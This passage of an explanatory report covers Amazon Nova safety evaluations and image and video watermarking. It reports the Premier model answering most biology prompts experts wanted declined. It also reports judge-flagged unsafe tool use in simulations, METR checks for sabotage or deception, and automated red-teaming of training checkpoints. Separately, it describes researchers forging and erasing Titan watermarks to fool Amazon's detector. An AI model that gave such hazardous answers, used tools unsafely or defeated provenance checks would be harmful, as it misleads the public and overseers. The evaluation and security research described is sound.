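The biology results are more worrying than that conclusion suggests. Nemesys gave Premier 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems, and three experts scored each answer. Premier refused 17 per cent of the prompts, partly deflected 18 per cent and answered the remaining 78 prompts directly. The experts had marked 44 of those 78 as questions it definitely should not answer, and Krishna and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 61 per cent. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy, 6.6 for completeness and 4.2 for safety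 risk, where lower is safer.

Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats. So the model could be below the threshold and still answer most of the questions that experts wanted it to decline. The threshold is meant to catch catastrophic capability, and staying below it is little evidence that ordinary refusals work. Nemesys also called its analysis limited and exploratory.

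Premier knew more about cyberattacks than Nova Pro but did not solve a larger share of 40 hacking puzzles. In one puzzle, content filters stopped the model before it could write the final attack, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that safety training may explain other unfinished attempts. If so, the test measured the model and its safeguards together and could have understated the model's capabilities. The Framework calls for measuring maximum capability first to avoid this.

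METR raised a similar point about the research tests. Filters had been running during the simulated research projects and might have hidden what the model could do, so METR advised Amazon to repeat some of them with the safeguards off. It had examined logs from these simulations for signs of sabotage or deception and found none. It also reviewed transcripts from six machine-learning engineering tasks, rescored the solutions and found each broken or well below the reference. Despite its concern about the filters, METR judged that Premier had not crossed the threshold for automated research.

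The simulations also provide a rare figure for one of the December 2024 models, Nova Pro. Over 100 rounds, judge models flagged behaviour such as unsafe use of tools in 33 per cent of scenarios with Pro and 56 per cent with Premier. Krishna and colleagues attribute Premier's higher rate to more complex interactions and report that nothing crossed a threshold. Even so, a more capable Nova model does not necessarily behave better.

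### Nova 2 Lite, and how independent the checks were

When Amazon launched Nova 2 in December 2025, it reported that the models it had assessed were below all three thresholds. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), published the next month, gives the details for one of them.

The human testing was much larger this time. Nemesys ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants and put the model below the CBRN threshold overall, but it found a "meaningful performance uplift" in the radiological domain. Participants with the model produced better scientific and technical parts of an attack plan. In response, Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring. This is the clearest case in these documents of an outside test finding a specific danger and leading to a change. Krishna and colleagues don't report the size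 of the uplift or a repeat of the study with the new filters. The stronger filters and monitoring also wouldn't carry over to a downloaded model such as Ergo.

Automated tests suggest that the model has considerable knowledge. Nova 2 Lite scored 29 per cent on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, where Nova Pro had scored 15 per cent. Expert virologists average 22.1 per cent, even with internet access. Building a weapon takes much more than answering such questions, so the uplift study is more important evidence.

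On 40 hacking challenges, the model improved on Nova Pro by 7.5 per cent, or three more solved if that means percentage points. The gains were mostly on the easy challenges, and the model often needed guidance. Amazon's testers also tried it in realistic practice networks, on its own and with human help, and found only marginal improvement. Krishna and colleagues at one point define the cyber threshold as enabling a "non-expert", but the Framework and their own conclusion specify a moderately skilled attacker. A model has to be more capable to turn a novice into a hacker than to help someone with training.

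METR again found the model below the threshold for automated research. It disclosed that it relied "primarily on evaluation results that Amazon shared", namely transcripts and benchmark scores, together with information that helped it rule out a serious underestimate of the model's capabilities. METR therefore provided a useful outside review of Amazon's tests but did not rerun them. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the work of Nemesys and METR on Premier as "independent verification", a phrase that fits Nemesys better than METR because Nemesys did its own testing.

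For Nova 2, Amazon also lists five providers that assessed how well the safety guardrails resist attacks: Chatterbox Labs, PrismAI, EnkryptAI, Grayswan and Aymara. It gives no scores from them.

### Testing a model while it is still in training

Amazon and Chatterbox Labs describe their work together in *Testing GenAI models alongside model builds*, a short, undated paper by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues. The published text is unfinished in places, and some sentences break off. Chatterbox's software runs on the customer's own computers, so Amazon could use it on unreleased models. After each major checkpoint (a saved version of a model in training), the software attacked Nova 2 by altering each prompt step by step until the model gave a harmful answer or the alterations ran out.

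Chatterbox didn't give Amazon the test prompts, and the people training the model received only a general account of its strengths and weaknesses. This reduces overlap between training data and test questions, a problem that weakened the internal benchmarks for the first Nova models. Repeated feedback may still lead developers to focus on one vendor's style of attack.

Dupuy and colleagues also found that safety didn't improve steadily from one version to the next. Developers had to keep adjusting the balance between refusing harmful requests and refusing too much. Red-team results for one checkpoint are therefore weak evidence about the next, and the results that matter are those for the version customers get.

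Amazon has since made testing central to its public position on AI safety. In Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026), published in September, the company argued that laboratories should release models only when they are safe and fully tested, but did not call for an industry slowdown. Two months later, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" (Moore, 2026, *'Get the foundation right'*). Amazon's own Framework, however, requires a model that crosses a threshold to wait for adequate safeguards. By Amazon's account, neither Premier nor the Nova 2 models it assessed triggered this requirement.

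## Watermarking images and video, and checking for the mark

Amazon's filters cannot act on an image after a customer downloads it from Canvas. Amazon marks its files to help people who come across them later find out whether a machine made them.

### Two marks, and an image that loses one

An invisible watermark is embedded in the image itself, typically as tiny changes to brightness or colour that form a pattern software can recognise. Amazon says it adds its mark during generation but hasn't published at which step. Canvas and Reel refine random noise into a compressed representation and then decode that into pixels, so Amazon could add the mark either in the initial noise or during decoding.

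C2PA metadata, also called Content Credentials, is a signed note attached to the file and named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that maintains the standard. For Canvas, the note records the model, the platform and the type of task. Anyone can read the note with Verify, a public website, and the signature lets a checker detect whether someone has altered it. Amazon began adding these notes to images from Canvas's predecessor, Titan Image Generator, in September 2024, according to AWS's *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2024). C2PA announced the plan to add them when Amazon joined its steering committee, whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google and OpenAI.

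Suppose a furniture shop makes a picture with Canvas. An employee halves its width, saves it again as a JPEG and posts it on a site that strips metadata. Someone who downloads the picture and puts it into Verify will find no credentials. The watermark may still be there, because it is in the pixels, but finding it requires Amazon's detector. For the original file, the credentials are more useful than the watermark because they give more detail and don't depend on an Amazon tool.

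At launch, Canvas had both the watermark and Content Credentials, while Reel had only the watermark. Reel 1.1 came out on 7 April 2025, and AWS News Feed's *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Nova Reel 1.1* (2025) dates the addition of credentials to 20 June. Reel videos made before then, including those made with 1.1, therefore probably have only the watermark.

### What the watermark is supposed to survive

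Amazon Science describes the image watermark as robust to rotation, resizing, colour inversion, flipping and "other efforts to remove the watermark". In *The Amazon Nova Family of Models*, Amazon lists the same four alterations but not the "other efforts". It says there only that it "enhanced the robustness", which could mean that the mark does better than an earlier one but still often fails.

The four alterations cause different problems for a detector. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels and can blur a fine pattern. Rotation and flipping move the pattern, so the detector has to find it in a new position. Colour inversion replaces each colour with its opposite, so a spot the mark made slightly brighter becomes slightly darker.

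Amazon doesn't mention cropping or saving again as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, though both are very common online. It presents the four changes it does name as examples, so it may have tested these two as well. For the kitchen picture, its stated claim covers the resizing but not the second save.

The claim about "other efforts" is much bigger. People usually rotate or resize a picture for reasons unrelated to the watermark, but someone who wants to remove the mark can keep trying different edits until one works. Surviving four ordinary edits is little evidence that the mark can resist deliberate removal. To support the claim, Amazon would need to report a test in which skilled people tried to remove the mark, and it reports none in either document.

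For video, Amazon marks every frame and claims that the mark and the detector withstand H.264 compression. H.264 is a common video format that saves space by storing mostly the changes between frames and discarding detail viewers are unlikely to notice, so it could remove an invisible mark. Many websites also compress uploads again. Amazon doesn't say how much compression the mark survives.

Amazon also gives no detection rate (the share of marked files the detector finds) or false-alarm rate (the share of unmarked files it wrongly flags) in either document, so "robust" could mean that the detector finds 60 or 99 out of 100 marked images after resizing.

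### Why a score is more useful than a yes or no

The following example is illustrative, because Amazon has not published its design. Suppose the watermark carries 32 bits, each a 0 or a 1. The detector reads 32 bits from any image it receives and counts how many match Amazon's. In an unmarked image each bit has an even chance of matching, so the probability that at least k of them match is

P(k or more) = [C(32, k) + C(32, k + 1) + … + C(32, 32)] / 2³²

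where C(32, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits from 32. If the detector requires 28 matches, 41,449 of the roughly 4.29 billion possible strings would pass. An unmarked image therefore passes by chance about once in 100,000.

Editing damages the mark. Assume that resizing and saving an image again gives each bit a 10 per cent chance of flipping, independently of the others. The detector then does as follows:

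| Matches required | Unmarked images that pass by chance | Edited, marked images found |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 3% |
| 28 | 1 in 100,000 | 79% |
| 27 | 1 in 18,000 | 91% |
| 24 | 1 in 290 | 99.7% |

Suppose a newspaper archive has a million images, and 1,000 of them are edited images with the mark. If the detector requires 28 matches, it finds about 789 of the marked images and raises about 10 false alarms. Lowering the requirement to 27 adds 117 correct finds and 47 false alarms.

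A yes-or-no detector doesn't show how close each case was. It gives the same result for an image with 32 matches, which is almost certainly marked, as for one with 27. In this archive, about seven in ten images with 27 matches carry the mark. An editor who could see the score might publish a finding on the image with 32 matches and look for other evidence on the one with 27.

The score isn't the probability that Amazon's model made the image. If only 100 of the million images carried the mark, one in five of those with exactly 27 matches would be marked. Amazon also presents the score as a way to detect edits to generated images. A lower score may result from editing, but a score near the threshold could also occur by chance.

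Making a detector robust to edits can also raise its false-alarm rate. One simple way to handle rotation, flipping and colour inversion is to test the image in all four right-angle positions, each with its mirror image, and then test all eight again with the colours inverted. An unmarked image then has 16 chances to pass, so the false-alarm rate at 28 matches could rise to about one in 6,500. A six-second Reel video has 144 frames, so a detector that accepted a match in any one frame could raise a false alarm as often as once in 720 unmarked videos. Combining the evidence from all the frames would be safer. Amazon doesn't say which approach it took, so a list of edits the mark survives isn't enough to judge the detector.

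### The detector Amazon promised

In both launch documents, Amazon promised a detection API, which would let other software send images and videos to the detector. According to the technical report, the API would let "anyone" check Nova content easily.

Amazon had done something similar with Titan Image Generator. When it announced the model in late 2023, each business that used it was to explain how people could check its images, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon’s New AI Image Generator Creates an ‘Invisible Watermark’ on Every Deepfake*. About five months later, on 23 April 2024, AWS released a detector in the Bedrock console and a preview of an API (AWS, 2024).

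Amazon's older Titan detector already gave a confidence score. In AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator and watermark detection API are now available*, it labels a Titan picture of an iguana "GENERATED" with the confidence level "HIGH". Amazon's December statement still presented confidence scores as an enhancement over "existing systems". The new scores may have been finer, or Amazon may have meant other companies' systems.

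The same developer then sends a picture of a meerkat made with Stable Diffusion XL, another company's image generator, and gets "NOT_GENERATED". AWS explains that this means the detector found no Titan watermark. But this image is also AI-generated, and a picture editor who saw only the label could mistake it for a photograph.

Amazon extended this detector to Canvas, but the instructions are in the documentation for the older model, AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator G1 model*. AWS writes there that the console tool and the API, both in public preview, recognise watermarks from Titan and Canvas in the Northern Virginia and Oregon regions. It calls detection "highly accurate" without giving a figure, and warns that results may be less accurate for modified images. It doesn't say when it added Canvas.

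The promise was therefore only partly kept:

- **Video:** the console accepts JPG and PNG files of up to 18 megabytes, and AWS mentions neither Reel nor video. Someone could upload a still from a Reel video, but AWS doesn't say that the detector recognises Reel's mark, so a negative answer would mean little.
- **Access:** the console is for people with AWS accounts, which is narrower than "anyone". Developers who want the API have to remove the latest version of Amazon's programming kit and install one that includes the detection functions.
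- **Scores:** the console instructions describe only two results, detected and not detected. The tool may show a confidence level as well, as it did for Titan.

The service cards make the detector harder to find. In the Canvas card, AWS mentions a "detection solution" for Nova images but links to the April 2024 post about Titan, which doesn't mention Nova. AWS makes the same claim for videos in the Reel card, but the Titan instructions don't support it. *Proving Where AI Content Came From*, a post on the independent technical blog Barking Iguana, concludes that AWS documents no operation, page or region for reading the watermark. This fits the documentation for Reel. It is wrong for Canvas, but the mistake is understandable because the instructions are filed under a different product.

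### Forged and erased marks

The false-alarm rates in the 32-bit example assume that nobody is trying to fool the detector. Wickens and Schulz (2024), of the AI security company HiddenLayer, showed in *Attack on AWS Bedrock’s ‘Titan’* that this assumption can fail. They tested Amazon's older image model after AWS opened a programme for reporting vulnerabilities.

They put Titan's watermark on a real photograph, and the detector reported it with high confidence. They also removed the watermark from a generated image without visibly changing it, and the detector then found no watermark. Both flaws affected both versions of Titan.

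Forging a watermark is arguably worse than removing one. Many generated images never had an Amazon watermark, so a careful checker already knows that a missing mark proves little, but a detected mark is supposed to be solid evidence. If someone can add the mark to a genuine photograph of a crime, the person shown in it can cite Amazon's own detector as proof that the picture is fake. A confidence score doesn't help, because it measures how clearly the mark is present, not who put it there.

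AWS changed the watermarking on 13 September 2024, before the researchers published their findings on 17 October. After the change, Titan marked only the parts of an image that it had altered, so a positive result may refer to just part of a picture, such as one object that Titan replaced in a real photograph. Wickens and Schulz praised the company's quick response and reported that it had fixed the flaws.

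Less than seven weeks after that publication, Amazon claimed that Canvas's watermark resists removal. The Titan research doesn't show that Canvas had the same weakness. Amazon says it developed a method for the Nova images, and may have designed it with these attacks in mind. But Amazon had recent evidence that outsiders could defeat one of its watermarks, which makes the lack of a published removal test for Canvas harder to excuse.

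### Checking files from retired models

Canvas and Reel are no longer on sale. AWS's *Model lifecycle* lists Canvas and both versions of Reel as legacy models from 30 March 2026, with an end-of-life date of 30 September. After that date, requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement. AWS's *Nova Reel* confirms that Reel is no longer available. Canvas was available for just under 22 months.

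They are part of a wider reduction. Amazon retired Premier and the first Nova speech model, Sonic, on 14 September. The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* describes a plan to concentrate on a single new frontier model, led by Pieter Abbeel, who joined Amazon from the robotics company Covariant. Amazon is keeping Nova 2 Lite, Nova 2 Sonic, a service for customising models and a tool for building agents, but is winding down Omni, which generates images as well as text. An Amazon spokesperson denied that the company was retreating and told the outlet that AI models remain one of its most important projects.

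The retirement doesn't affect C2PA metadata. If a Canvas image or a later Reel 1.1 video still has its credentials, anyone can read them in Verify without Amazon having to keep a model running. Files that have lost their credentials, including the kitchen picture, have only the watermark.

A watermark detector doesn't need the image generator, so Amazon could keep the detector after retiring the generator. The European edition of AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator G1 model* still had the detection instructions on 12 October 2026, after both Titan and Canvas had reached their end dates. That doesn't prove the tool works, since companies often leave old instructions online. AWS's 2024 sample code requires the developer to name the model whose mark the detector should look for, and AWS doesn't say whether the detector accepts the name of a retired model. Amazon also has less commercial reason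 to maintain a preview tool for image models it no longer offers.

A business with an archive of generated images can also check them against its own records, if it kept any. Barking Iguana recommends recording the model, the request, the prompt and a hash of each image when it is made. A hash is a short code calculated from the exact contents of a file. It identifies an untouched copy, but the resized kitchen picture would have a different hash, so the shop would have to match it to the original by other means.

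Anyone with an AWS account and an old Canvas image can try the detector. A useful test would include the original, a resized copy and an ordinary photograph, since a detector that returned the same result for all three would be useless. AWS documents no equivalent check for Reel videos without credentials, so a viewer who suspects that Reel made a video would have to ask Amazon.
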